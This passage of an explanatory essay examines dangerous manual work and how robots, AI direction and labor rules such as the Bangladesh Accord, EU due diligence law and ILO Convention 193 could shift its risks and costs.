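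Demonstrations show rapid progress. The robot maker Figure reported in September 2026 that its humanoids completed 56 percent of trials of tasks such as folding towels and making beds in 30 unfamiliar homes, compared with 9 percent for a version that had not learned from Figure's data on human behavior (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*). But failure is more serious in a sewer than in a home, because a person may need to go in and get the robot. If a robot got stuck in one manhole in 100, Kumbakonam's workers would still have to enter five of the town's 500 manholes.

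*Four Key Roadblocks for Humanoid Robot Deployment in 2026* (Blake, 2026) lists other limits. Humanoids run for two to four hours on a charge, while industrial shifts last eight to twelve. Their hands still regularly fail to grip things. Industrial models cost $30,000 to $150,000 to make, and few have worked long enough to show how many years they will last.

The machines that routinely keep people out of danger are specialized ones, such as India's sewer robots, driverless mine trucks and Ukraine's supply robots. Where engineers have to invent a machine for one site, progress can be very slow. Three nuclear reactors melted down at Fukushima, Japan, in 2011. By the spring of 2025, remotely operated devices had removed less than a gram of the estimated 880 tonnes of melted fuel and debris.

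Even a humanoid robot that worked perfectly would not be worth buying everywhere. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks if it replaced labor at $30 an hour. Shoba Kirubakaran, who packs aprons in a textile factory in Karur, southern India, earns $90 a month for a 54-hour week, or about 38 cents an hour. The table applies Binder's method to her pay, then adds a hypothetical job with the same pay that kills one worker in 500 each year.

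| Work the robot replaces | Cost per hour | Time to recover $30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| American labor in Binder's example | $30 | 6 weeks |
| Packing in Karur | $0.38 | Almost 9 years |
| Dangerous job at the same pay, full cost with *V* = $275,000 | $0.58 | Almost 6 years |
| Dangerous job at the same pay, full cost with *V* = $10 million | $7.51 | 5 to 6 months |

These times leave out electricity, repairs and interest, so the real times would be longer. If the robot lasted three years, it would have to cost less than about $10,000 to replace packers in Karur. If employers had to pay India's income-scaled value of life for each death, they would have more reason to buy a robot, but not enough to buy one at $30,000.

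### People working under AI direction

AI may change manual work well before robots take it over. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect AI to automate office work first, because it needs no new machinery and there is more data to learn from. AI would then direct human workers. Someone on a building site might wear a camera and microphone while software tracked their movements, suggested improvements, and coordinated the crew. In a second stage, robots would replace the workers and build more robots. A third stage would use microscopic machines.

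They estimate that the first stage could raise physical output about tenfold, by multiplying three gains:

- **Better workers (2×).** Studies suggest that the very best manual workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, and AI coaching could bring most people close to that level or beyond it.
- **Better firms (3×).** Top firms are about three times as productive as the average, partly because of how they plan and organize work.
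- **More workers (2×).** People who lose office jobs could double the manual workforce.

The product is 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round to about 10. This estimate is probably too high because the gains overlap. Top firms are more productive partly because they hire better workers and own better equipment, which AI advice cannot quickly supply. Twice as many miners will not dig twice as much ore if they share the same tunnel and drills. Davidson and Hadshar call their work a rough research note and are unsure whether manual wages would rise or fall.

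They do not estimate how this would affect safety. If the manual workforce doubled and each worker's risk stayed the same, deaths would double. An employer could use the same camera to hurry a worker or to warn him that a wall is cracking, but one that pays little for deaths has more reason to use it for speed. AI direction could also delay robots. If it doubled each worker's output at the same pay, five people could do the work of ten for $9,520, and the employer would reject even the $15,000 machine.

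For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar estimate how long robots would take to double their own number. American manufacturers produce about $2.6 trillion of value a year with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment, which suggests a doubling time of roughly two years. Running factories day and night under better management could cut that to about one. Their other method assumes a $100,000 robot that does the work of six people paid $40,000 a year each, so it earns back its price in five months. After allowing for the time and cost of building new factories, they again estimate about a year, although they write "a few years" in one line of the appendix.

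Binder gets a similar answer from US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another. He finds that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year, even without new technology. The first doubling would take several years, because today's economy has few such robots. He thinks factories might employ more people than before during that time.

Both estimates assume AI that can do all human cognitive work and control robots as well as people control their bodies. They also rely on American data. Six workers in Karur together earn about $6,500 a year, so the same $100,000 robot, replacing all six, would take more than 15 years to save its price in wages. So robots would probably go to rich countries first, and reach low-paid hazardous jobs only once they were far more plentiful.

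People often object that some tasks will resist automation. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, output could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, because those freed from the other 19 could do the remaining one. That may be right about growth, but if the remaining task were clearing jammed machines or entering tanks, the economy would grow by moving more people into dangerous work.

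### What happens to wages

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) models what happens to pay once AI can do everything people do. In his model, as computing power expands, AI takes over all the work that growth depends on ("bottleneck" work) but may leave some of the rest ("supplementary" work) to people. Wages settle at the value of the computing power that could do the same job. If the computing power needed to clean a manhole could earn $3 doing something else, nobody would pay a person much more than $3 to clean it. For physical work, the cost of the robot also counts. Labor's share of national income falls toward zero because computing power keeps growing while the number of workers does not.

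Restrepo, quoted in Fortune (2026), says that much of today's work "may never be automated" because computing power is worth more elsewhere. If hand-sorting scrap in Accra is supplementary in this sense, people might keep doing it indefinitely, even though machines could. The wage ceiling would also limit what compensation laws can achieve. If a worker can't cost more in total than a machine that does the same job, an employer that has to pay more for deaths must either lower wages or buy the machine.

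In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh describe wages as the outcome of a race between automation and investment. In their model, machines take over the simplest tasks first. This crowds workers into the remaining tasks and lowers their pay, while investment in equipment raises pay by making them more productive. Wages can rise indefinitely if automation is slow enough, but they collapse if machines can eventually do every task. They can fall sooner if automation outpaces investment, and scarce resources such as land can make the fall worse.

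In this model, physical workers' pay could rise for a time if AI mastered their tasks last and investors supplied plenty of equipment. Higher pay would encourage employers to buy machines, as it did when farm labor became scarce. If office work were automated quickly, manual pay could fall instead, and people would keep doing dangerous jobs until robots became very cheap. Neither model is built around the debt, caste or visa rules that keep many people in hazardous work, so pay in those jobs could be lower than either implies.

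### Operating a robot from another country

A remote robot operator can also work in a country with lower wages. Robots restock shelves in more than 300 Tokyo convenience stores while Astro Robotics employees monitor them from Manila, according to Human Progress' *Japanese convenience stores are hiring robots run by workers in the Philippines*. When a robot drops a can, an operator puts on a headset and uses joysticks to pick it up.

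About 60 workers in the Philippines oversee robots in Japanese convenience stores. They step in about 4 percent of the time and earn $250 to $315 a month, according to Slashdot's *Japanese Convenience Stores Are Hiring Robots Run By Workers in the Philippines*, a summary of reporting by the news site Rest of World. That is roughly Manila's minimum wage and about a fifth of full-time pay at Tokyo's minimum wage. Manila Bulletin's *Transforming work* (2023) presents not having to move to Japan as an advantage for Filipinos. They can stay with their families, but they give up the chance of a Japanese wage.

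Restocking drinks is fairly safe, so the case is better evidence about pay than about danger. The same arrangement in a sewer or a ship's tank would make the work much safer, because *p* would fall almost to zero even if the wage stayed low. But it would be practical only where the connection was reliable and the robot could do the job without a person beside it.

As robots improve, companies save less by hiring operators in countries with lower pay. If each robot needs its own operator, hiring in Manila instead of Tokyo saves about $1,050 a month per robot. If robots need help only 4 percent of the time, one person could cover at most 25 of them, and the saving falls to about $42 a month per robot. There would also be far fewer jobs for operators.

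New companies are building businesses around the stage between manual work and full automation, in which people operate robots remotely. According to International Business Times' *Robots Are Taking Over Some Human Jobs* (2026), the San Francisco startup Aktoria Robotics rents out remote operators across the United States, India and Mexico, and claims that its clients save at least 50 percent compared with employing their own. Some of that saving could come from sharing operators among several clients, and the rest from lower wages.

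### Recording workers to train robots

Kirubakaran, the packer in Karur, is also helping to train robots. One day in 2026, men walked through her factory handing out cameras and smart glasses, and she recorded her hands as she worked, for the third time. NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) reports that she learned what the recordings were for from its journalist. "Nobody told me anything about it," she said.

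Developers want millions of hours of such footage because the internet has far less information about how hands move than about how people write. Some workers get hourly pay for recording themselves, but many seem to do it only because their employer tells them to. Figure's jump from 9 to 56 percent suggests that the footage can be highly valuable, but workers who do not know what it is for cannot ask for a share of that value.

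The practice extends beyond India. Zhou (2026), in *Sensors, head-mounted cameras, recordings*, describes Chinese companies recruiting large numbers of people to collect data for robots. In the United States, Fernando Flores, who knows he is training a robot, can spend eight hours a day steering it as it pours the same cup of coffee, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026).

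Kirubakaran may keep her job for some time. Ravi Shankar, who runs Objectways, a company in Karur that sells such recordings, expects robots to cost more than people in India. He told NPR that his Indian clients want robots for jobs they cannot fill (for example, tapping rubber trees), remote jobs (dusting solar panels), and grueling jobs (removing stems from chiles). If his clients are typical, companies will use robots first where workers are scarce, which is often not where the work is most dangerous.

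### Who gains when machines arrive

Suppose the employer in the earlier example buys the $17,000 machine while its ten workers still cost $19,040. The employer saves $2,040 a year, or $204 per worker, though competition may force it to pass some of that on to customers. Anyone who stays to run the machine may be safer, unless the machine creates a new hazard, as coal-cutting machines did by producing dust.

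Whether the workers who leave end up better off depends on their next job. Each earned $1,900 a year and could expect $4 in compensation, but bore $300 of risk, so the old job was worth $1,604 a year. A safe job that pays $1,800 leaves them $196 better off. If the best they can find is casual work at $1,000, they lose $604, which is more than the employer could make up even by giving them everything it saved.

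If AI is replacing office workers at the same time, that second outcome becomes more likely, because more people will be competing for the safe jobs. More of the gains would go to whoever owns the robots and computers. Binder adds that governments have listened to citizens partly because they needed them as taxpayers and soldiers. A government that could rely on machines for both would have less reason to share the gains with the people those machines replaced.

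## Is consent enough to justify hiring people for avoidable danger?

A worker who earns $1,900 a year in a dangerous job, and could earn only $1,000 in casual work, has good reason to want the job even if a machine could do it. Some philosophers and economists think his choice largely settles the moral question. Their argument has four premises:

1. The worker agrees to the job.
2. The job is better for him than his alternatives.
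3. It harms nobody else.
4. Banning it would leave him worse off.

If all four are true, they conclude, an employer may hire him despite the avoidable danger, and the state should not interfere.

### Four hard cases

The first premise fails if the worker doesn't know the risk. If Sama hired Daniel Motaung without telling him about the graphic posts, as he alleges, then Motaung agreed to a different job from the one he was given. Hughes (2018) writes in *Paying People to Risk Life or Limb* that most scholars think employers should disclose risks to applicants. A warning on the first day comes too late for someone who has already moved to another country for the job.

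A migrant in debt may know the risk and still be unable to act on it. Suppose a Nepali man borrows $1,500 at 30 percent interest to pay a recruiter, then finds that the building site is far more dangerous than the recruiter said. If he goes home, he owes $450 a year in interest and has no foreign wage to pay it. Staying may now be his best option, but only because of the debt he took on to get the job. A fair test of the second premise would compare the job with his life before he borrowed. *Consent to Labour Exploitation* argues that how much a worker's consent counts depends on whether one starts from fairness, dignity or coercion, so labor law and criminal law can reasonably treat the same migrant differently.

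Children are a clearer case. One of the nine people who died on the *Rasi* was 17, and hardly anyone thinks a child's agreement can justify such work. But the fourth premise may still be true. Prashant Bharadwaj, Leah Lakdawala and Nicholas Li found that after India restricted child labor in 1986, children's wages fell and more children worked, probably because poor families needed to replace the lost income. Hiring a child for dangerous work can therefore be wrong even where a ban alone does harm.

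The hardest case is an informed adult with one poor alternative, such as a digger in Kolwezi who knows that pits collapse. Having few options doesn't make his consent worthless, since a patient who will die without an amputation can still validly consent to one. But the patient's consent doesn't entitle the surgeon to charge any price or skip the anesthetic, and the digger's consent may not entitle the pit owner to leave out the props that help prevent a collapse.

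The third premise is also doubtful for much of this work. Srinath Soren died after going into a Delhi sewer to rescue two other men. Families lose a parent's income and company, and a worker who goes down without a harness makes it harder for the next worker to insist on one.

### When both sides gain

The American philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued in *Exploitation* (1996) that a deal can benefit both sides and still take unfair advantage of one of them. It is difficult to say what makes such a deal unfair. The reason doesn't seem to be simply that one side gets too much of the gain. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001), a lost hiker pays $1,000 for a bottle of water that will save her life. If she values her life at $1 million, she gets 99.9 percent of the gain, yet the seller seems to be exploiting her.

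The $1,900 worker raises the same problem. After allowing for the risk, his job is worth $604 a year more to him than casual work. If the employer's alternative is the $20,000 machine that replaces ten workers, hiring him saves the employer only $96. He then gets 86 percent of the joint gain because his alternative is so bad. Splitting the gain equally would cut his pay by $254.

Wertheimer's own test compares a wage or price with the one people would agree on in a competitive market, with good information and no undue pressure. By this test, a cobalt depot cheats diggers if it understates the metal in their ore. But where many employers compete for a very large number of poor workers, the competitive wage may be tiny and still pass the test. Richard points out in *Wage Exploitation as Disequilibrium Price* that defenses of low wages often depend on the idea that a competitive wage is fair.

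They also depend on what Wertheimer called the non-worseness claim. It holds that if an employer has every right not to hire someone, hiring him can't be morally worse than not hiring him, provided that he consents, both benefit, and nobody else is harmed. If a shipowner scraps a ship in Denmark, few people blame him for giving Bangladeshi workers nothing. It is then hard to explain why an owner who sells a ship to a yard in Chattogram, which gives those workers jobs they want, has done something worse.

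The philosopher Matt Zwolinski defends this reasoning in *Sweatshops, Choice, and Exploitation* (2007). He argues that a worker's choice matters both because it is the worker's to make and because it is evidence of what the worker prefers. Governments and boycott campaigns therefore need a strong reason to take the option away. He also doubts that workers have a moral right to better conditions than they accepted. In *Price Gouging, Non-Worseness, and Distributive Justice* (2009), he adds that the non-worseness claim shows only that a deal is permissible, not that the person who profits from it is virtuous.

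Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Exploitation, Social Justice* suggests that if exploiting people is no worse than ignoring them, ignoring them may be worse than most of us think. The shipowner who scraps ships in Denmark would then owe poor workers something too.

Another reply is that being free to do nothing does not make someone free to act badly. The philosopher Joe Horton imagines two children trapped in a collapsing building. A passerby who would lose both arms by going in may stay outside. But if he goes in and could save both children without further injury, it is wrong to save only one, even though that child is better off than if he had stayed outside.

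An employer rarely faces a choice that clean, because safety usually costs something. But it may be able to pay for safety and still gain from hiring. Suppose that harnesses and gas detectors cost $50 a year per worker and halve the risk:

| | Worker's yearly gain over casual work | Employer's yearly saving over the machine, per worker |
|---|---|---|
| No safety gear | $604 | $96 |
| Safety gear costing $50 | $752 | $48 |

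Hiring a worker without safety gear still leaves both sides better off than if the employer bought the machine. But the non-worseness claim compares this only with not hiring, and critics think the employer should have hired the worker and provided the gear.

**Background injustice.** Other critics look at why the worker's alternatives are so poor. The political philosopher Hillel Steiner argues that a deal is exploitative when an earlier injustice lets one side gain more and the other less than they otherwise would. Many of India's sewer cleaners are exploited in this sense, because caste discrimination keeps them out of better work.

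Zwolinski replies with the example of a builder who charges the normal price to repair a house that an arsonist burned down. The builder profits from an injustice but exploits nobody. This is a good answer to the view that profiting from any past wrong is exploitation, but it does little to defend the sewer contractor, because discrimination lowers the wage that the sewer cleaner can demand, while the homeowner pays the same price as anyone else.

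Even if hiring on such terms is wrong, stopping it may not help. The philosopher Allen Wood warned that a ban could leave a vulnerable person to "an even worse fate than being exploited". If the law requires the $50 gear, keeping the workers still costs the employer less than buying the machine. But if the gear costs $150, the machine costs less, so the employer buys it and each worker loses $604. Wood suggests reducing people's vulnerability directly, for example by giving them a fallback income so they can refuse the worst jobs.

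### Is danger money itself a problem?

Hughes has a different objection, which would apply even if the pay were generous. He imagines a couple at a mountain cabin who pay a courier 50 percent extra to bring them truffles along a dangerous road in a storm. The courier has plenty of safer work, so the extra pay is his only reason to go. Hughes argues that the courier is using the danger to his own life as a means of earning money, and that the couple are wrong to invite him to do so. If the courier were carrying supplies to a clinic, he might be going to help the patients and accepting the extra pay as fair compensation.

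His argument draws on Kant's principle that nobody should treat a person, including himself, merely as a means, but it makes an exception for people who need the money to survive. A contractor could offer sewer work to a man who cannot otherwise feed his family, if the man consents, the pay is fair and the contractor takes reasonable steps to reduce the risk. But it would usually be wrong to offer a well-paid tree surgeon an extra-dangerous climb when he only wants the money for a bigger house.

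But the courier doesn't want the danger. He would happily take the money if the road turned out to be safe, so the danger hardly seems to be his means of earning it. Bailey (2020), in *Dangerous Work, Intention, and the Ethics of Hazard Pay*, also questions this step, but then develops an account of "means" that supports Hughes. Someone who thinks adults may take risks to improve their lives, and not only to save them, will probably still side with the tree surgeon.

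### The Summers memo

If employers should pay for more safety than workers can bargain for, someone has to decide how much a life is worth. An internal World Bank memo became notorious for answering that question in terms of wages. Summers (1991), in *The Lawrence Summers Memo*, asked whether the Bank should encourage polluting industries to move to poor countries. Summers was then the Bank's chief economist. The memo gave three reasons why it should:

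- Pollution makes people ill and kills them, which costs them earnings, and those losses are smallest where wages are lowest.
- The first units of pollution probably do less harm than later ones, so countries with clean air can absorb more.
- People care more about a clean environment as they get richer.

The memo called the logic of dumping toxic waste in the lowest-wage country "impeccable". It introduced the subject with "Just between you and me", and people have disputed ever since how seriously Summers meant it. Left Business Observer attributes the memo to both Summers and his colleague Lant Pritchett. Pritchett later said that the leaked version had lost its context and its irony. Mokhiber and Weissman (1999) were skeptical, putting the word "spoof" in quotation marks in *Memo Misfire*. Reporters were still asking Summers about the memo in March 2001, according to Harvard Magazine's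 *Toxic Memo* (2001).

The memo's argument deserves an answer even if it was a joke. Global Policy Forum reports that the memo ended with the point that the moral objections to it would count equally against every Bank proposal for liberalization. Economists who found the conclusion repellent therefore had to say which of their usual premises they rejected.

Suppose a factory's smoke will kill one person a year wherever it stands. People in a rich country would pay $10 million a year to get rid of it, and people in a poor country would accept it for $200,000. If the rich country pays the poor one $1 million a year to take the factory, both prefer the result, but one person still dies each year. If the rich country sends the factory without paying, the poor country is worse off. Measuring harm by lost earnings, as the memo did, is even cruder, because the death of someone too old to work would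 count for almost nothing.

In *Pollution Transfers and School Vouchers*, Hausman and McPherson (2010) describe the memo's argument as ordinary welfare economics, the branch of economics that judges whether policies make people better off. They criticize this framework for treating people as better off whenever they get more of what they prefer, without considering whether they understand the danger, whether poverty explains why they would accept it for so little money, or whether the exchange is fair.

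### Whose value of life should count?

The low local value of a life is easier to justify when workers themselves pay for safety. Suppose 1,000 shipbreakers in Bangladesh each earn $1,560 a year, and one of them is killed each year. Equipment that prevented that death would cost $500,000, or $500 per worker. At the income-scaled value of about $200,000 per life, each worker would give up $200 for it. If the yard cut wages by $500 to pay for the equipment, each worker would be $300 worse off by his own valuation. Insisting on a rich-country value would make workers buy safety they don't want at that price.

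If the shipowner pays instead, each worker gets something worth $200 to them for free. They might prefer $500 in cash, but nobody is offering them that. The local value reflects how poor workers would spend their own money, but it doesn't justify a rich company spending little to prevent their deaths.

Workers can still lose their jobs if the company has to pay for the risk. If each death is valued at $10 million, a 1-in-1,000 annual risk of death adds $10,000 a year to the cost of employing a shipbreaker, more than six times his pay. A yard that had to pay this would probably replace many of its cutters with hydraulic shears. Owners might keep sending ships to Bangladesh, because the extra money they get for selling there exceeds the expected cost of the deaths, even at $10 million each. There would be enough money to protect the remaining workers, but many of those replaced would need other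 work.

### Unnecessary risk, in armies and companies

The philosopher Bradley Strawser bases his case for using drones in a just war on the duties of the person giving the orders rather than the consent of the person taking the risk. Under his principle of unnecessary risk (quoted in Olsthoorn, 2022, *Killing from a Safe Distance*), someone who orders another person to achieve a good goal must not, other things being equal, expose that person to a potentially lethal risk unless the risk helps achieve the goal in a way that safer means cannot. The person giving the order also must not choose means that are unjust or make the world worse.

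Much of this also applies to civilian employers. If a robot can clean a sewer as well as a man can, an employer needs a justification for sending the man down. His consent isn't enough, because it doesn't make the risk necessary. Some common objections to drones, such as that soldiers should share the risks of war or that safe wars are too easy to start, matter less for work like sewer cleaning, where workers aren't expected to prove their courage.

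The principle is less helpful for deciding how much to spend on safety. If the only safe alternative is the $40,000 machine from the earlier example, whether the risk is "unnecessary" depends on the value of a life, which is the question the memo raised. An employer could also object that other things are not equal. A pilot who moves from a cockpit to a drone control room keeps his salary, but a digger replaced by an excavator may lose his. The principle therefore makes a stronger case for harnesses and gas detectors than for excavators, because they reduce the risk without taking away the job.

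It also matters whether the person can refuse. Strawser wrote about orders, and a soldier who disobeys may go to prison. An employee can usually quit, so his employer may have a weaker duty than a commander does. That difference is small for a migrant whose visa ties him to one employer, and it disappears for a prisoner or for the miners M23 forced underground.

In *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022), the philosopher Erich Riesen extends the principle to psychological harm and the burden of guilt. He uses it to defend weapons that choose their own targets, though Strawser thinks other moral objections rule them out. Under Riesen's version, a platform should not show content moderators footage of a killing if software could judge it equally well. If software makes more mistakes, the platform could still blur the images and limit the moderators'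 hours.

### What the two sides would accept

Defenders and critics of dangerous work mostly agree that an employer must disclose the risk, let workers leave, and pay any compensation it owes. Even these conditions would rule out an army contract in a language the recruit can't read, and a job that a worker can't leave because his employer controls his visa. Hughes and many critics of sweatshops would add fair pay and reasonable safety measures.

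They disagree about what an employer owes a worker who has met all those conditions and still has no better option. Zwolinski would probably let the worker and the employer decide even whether to include the $50 safety gear, while most of his critics would require it. The critics face a harder choice about the $150 gear, because requiring it would lead this employer to buy the machine instead. Some would require it anyway, accepting the loss of the job to maintain a decent standard, and others would require it only if someone richer than the worker paid for it.

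## Which rules move the risk to those who profit?

Governments, courts and unions have tried several ways to make someone richer than the worker pay for safety. In the earlier formula, an employer compares the yearly cost of a machine with the yearly cost of using people, *n*(*w*₀ + *a* + *pL*). The rules below change different parts of that comparison.

| Rule | What it changes | Who enforces it | How firms avoid it |
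|---|---|---|---|
| Ban, or required machine | Adds an expected penalty to the cost of people | Inspectors, police, courts | Hiring through informal contractors |
| Safety standard | Lowers *p*, at a cost per worker | Inspectors | Tidying up for announced visits |
| Liability | Raises *L*, or moves it to the buyer | Courts, insurers | Outsourcing, independent contractors |
| Due diligence | Adds an expected fine for the buyer | Regulators | Paper audits, or leaving the region |
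| Disclosure | Can raise *a*, because workers learn *p* | Regulators, journalists, workers | Vague job titles, secrecy agreements |
| Collective bargaining | Raises pay and lowers *p* | Unions, arbitrators | Short contracts, firing organizers |

### Bans and limits

India's ban on sending unprotected workers into sewers has done little, because contractors rarely expect a conviction. A US tax on matches made with white phosphorus, whose fumes rotted match workers' jawbones, was far more successful. A safer compound had been available since the 1890s, but it cost slightly more and no manufacturer wanted to switch alone. In 1912 Congress taxed white phosphorus matches at two cents per hundred, which made them too expensive to sell, and manufacturers soon stopped making them. Officials could enforce the tax by examining the matches, but an inspector can't tell from a clean sewer whether a man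 or a robot cleaned it.

A strict exposure limit can lead employers to buy machines without requiring any particular one. In 1978 the US government sharply limited the cotton dust that caused brown lung disease in textile mills. Many mills complied by buying faster, cleaner machinery, which they also wanted for other reasons. Complying cost them well under half of what the government had forecast, and brown lung became rare. The limit probably worked so well because the new machines nearly paid for themselves anyway, which is not true of hydraulic shears in Bangladesh.

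### Inspection and the Bangladesh Accord

The best evidence on inspections comes from California, where the safety regulator chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. In 2012 David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the regulator could have picked but didn't. Injuries fell by 9.4 percent more at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries by 26 percent more, with no detectable loss of jobs or sales. But these were established firms that kept injury records and could pay fines. Bangladeshi inspectors had much less power over Ferdous Steel, where nine workers died a month after the inspectors began legal action.

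In Bangladesh's garment industry, foreign buyers supplied some of that power. On April 24, 2013, the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed 1,134 people. Cracks had appeared the day before, but managers had ordered the garment workers back inside. Within weeks, clothing brands and unions signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety. More than 200 brands eventually joined, and the agreement covered about 1,600 factories with 2 million workers.

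Independent engineers inspected each factory and published what they found. A factory that refused to make repairs lost the business of every brand in the Accord. Brands had to make sure their suppliers could afford the repairs, through higher prices or loans if necessary. Unions could take a brand to binding arbitration if it broke its promises. They did so twice, and in one case the brand settled in 2018 for $2.3 million, most of it for repairs.

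By then, factories had fixed more than 80 percent of the hazards engineers had found. No garment factory disaster on the scale of Rana Plaza has happened since, although such events are too rare for that to prove much. The Accord protected workers only from the hazards on its list. Its engineers had not been checking boilers when one exploded at an Accord factory in 2017 and killed 13 people.

At the local value of life, the repairs may not have looked worthwhile. A common estimate put their cost at around $300,000 a factory, or $240 a worker. With a ten-year loan at 10 percent, that comes to about $39 per worker a year. Fires and collapses had killed roughly 1,500 of about 3 million garment workers in the ten years to 2013, a yearly risk of about 1 in 20,000. Avoiding that risk is worth $10 per worker a year if a life is valued at $200,000, and $500 if it is valued at $10 million. These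 figures leave out injuries, which were numerous and severe at Rana Plaza, but even counting them, workers might have refused to pay for the repairs out of their own wages.

The brands may not have paid either. Mark Anner, an American labor scholar, found that the price buyers paid for Bangladeshi cotton trousers fell by about 13 percent in the five years after the collapse. A brand could therefore sign the Accord and still leave much of the cost to its suppliers.

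### Making the buyer liable

Workers' compensation puts the cost of an injury on the employer, but in an outsourcing chain the employer may be a small contractor. The claimants in *Begum v Maran* and the Kenyan cases against Meta want courts to hold a richer company responsible. Whether that would change how the company behaves depends on the size of the awards.

Suppose a tool that blurs images lowers a moderator's yearly chance of PTSD from 5 to 4 percent but slows the work by 10 percent, which would cost about $500 a year per moderator at Sama's pay. If the company pays $4,600 per case, the average under Facebook's American settlement, the tool saves it an expected $46 a year per moderator. If it pays the $390,000 that each Kenyan moderator is asking for, the tool saves $3,900. The tool saves the company more than it costs once awards exceed $50,000 per case.

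Kenya's government has favored protecting the companies that buy outsourced work. A bill introduced in the Senate in 2024 would make the local outsourcing firm alone responsible for its workers' claims, so that content moderators could no longer sue a client such as Meta. That December, President William Ruto told a public meeting that nobody would take the outsourcing companies to court again. The bill was still before parliament in 2025. Its supporters hope to attract employers to a country where many young people have no work.

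Under such a law, outsourcing firms could charge clients more to cover the risk, so Meta might still bear some of the cost. But a contractor can also close, or quit content moderation as Sama did in 2023, and sick workers may then have nobody to sue who can afford to pay damages.

The American clothing industry offers some evidence that buyers can change how contractors treat workers. In the 1990s the US Labor Department used its power to stop shipments of clothes that contractors had sewn in violation of wage law. A delay of a few weeks could ruin a season's sales, so manufacturers agreed to monitor their contractors. The economist David Weil found that contractors under the strictest monitoring broke minimum wage law much less often. His study measured pay, not injuries, which may be harder for a buyer to monitor.

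### Due diligence and forced labor

Due diligence is a company's duty to look for, prevent and remedy harm in its own operations and its suppliers'. In 2024 the EU made this compulsory for large companies through the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, but it cut the law back before it took effect. Under the new thresholds, set out in Eubelius' *Omnibus I package*, the directive covers EU companies only if they have more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, up from 1,000 employees and €450 million. It covers companies from elsewhere if they have more than €1.5 billion of turnover in the EU, according to DLA Piper's *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive*.

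Member states have until July 26, 2028 to write the directive into national law, and companies must comply from July 2029. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Omnibus I CSRD and CS3D simplification* (2026). That could be billions of euros for a large technology company, though the expected fine is much smaller because regulators will probably investigate few cases.

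Workers lost more when the amendments deleted the original directive's EU-wide rule on when victims could sue a company for failing in its duty. The amendments leave the matter to national law, as EAPIL's *EP's First Reading on the Proposal* (2025) explains. A moderator in Nairobi might therefore have a claim against a company in one EU country and none against a similar company in another. Global Witness gives a similar warning in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU CSDDD weakened by omnibus corporate lobbying*, but still thinks governments can protect people by writing good national laws.

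When several risks are equally serious, a company may start with its direct business partners, according to a European Parliament summary. This favors data workers over miners. Sama sold its services directly to OpenAI, while traders, exporters, smelters and component makers stand between a miner at Rubaya and a server company.

There is little evidence yet on whether due diligence laws reduce injuries. France has had one since 2017, but most of the lawsuits under it have concerned whether companies' published plans were good enough. Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act led many buyers to leave Congo instead of improving its mines. The EU directive treats cutting off a supplier as a last resort, which should make such withdrawals less likely.

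A separate EU law, the Forced Labour Regulation, bans the sale of goods made with forced labor, meaning work that people did not choose and did under threat of punishment. It is due to apply from December 14, 2027, to companies of any size. The law could in principle keep a server out of Europe if the server contained tantalum that M23 had forced people to dig. But the authorities would have to prove the link, which they could seldom do once a smelter had mixed ore from several countries. Since 2022, the United States has made enforcement easier for goods from Xinjiang, in western China, by presuming that they all involve forced labor unless the importer proves otherwise.

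### Platform work in Europe

In September 2025 a delivery rider in Nicosia, Cyprus, said that if he had an accident, "the company will not pay anything for me" (Thoughts of European, *Zero for 27*, 2026). He earned €8 to €10 an hour before tax. Companies that assign work through apps usually treat the worker as self-employed, which makes *L* close to zero.

The EU's Platform Work Directive, also from 2024, addresses this directly. If the facts indicate that a platform controls the work, the law presumes that the worker is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Platforms must also explain their automated systems, let people contest important decisions, and declare work in the country where it is done, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026).

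*Only four EU countries met the deadline* (Stawiska, 2026) reports that just four member states passed the necessary laws by December 2, 2026. The tags on *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026) suggest that they were Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) listed three the day before the deadline, not including Lithuania. About half of the remaining states were still debating their laws. States that missed the deadline risk EU fines, but a rider who is hurt before the new laws pass may have to rely on older national law.

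A platform can also avoid becoming an employer by using a subcontractor's workers. This is common in German food delivery, and the Bundesrat, which represents Germany's state governments, has suggested requiring platforms to employ riders directly. Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) support the idea in *Employees without Employers*. Germany imposed a similar rule on large meat processors in 2021, after COVID-19 spread through plants staffed by migrant contract workers, and the companies moved thousands of those workers onto their own payrolls. The same rule for content moderation would make Meta the employer of its moderators in Germany.

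### What Convention 193 covers

On June 12, 2026, the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labor standards, adopted the first global treaty on platform work, Convention No. 193, by a vote of 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions. RIPESS (2026), a network of cooperatives and similar groups, reports that the United States and New Zealand voted against it and that 11 governments abstained, including those of India, Bangladesh, Germany and the United Kingdom.

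The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) covers online and in-person work by employees and the self-employed. The treaty requires governments to take steps to ensure a safe and healthy working environment, prevent work-related disease, and let workers leave a situation they reasonably believe is an imminent and serious danger. Bot Populi's *Can the new ILO convention on decent work in the platform economy* points out that governments must guarantee the minimum wage to employees but need only consider it for the self-employed.

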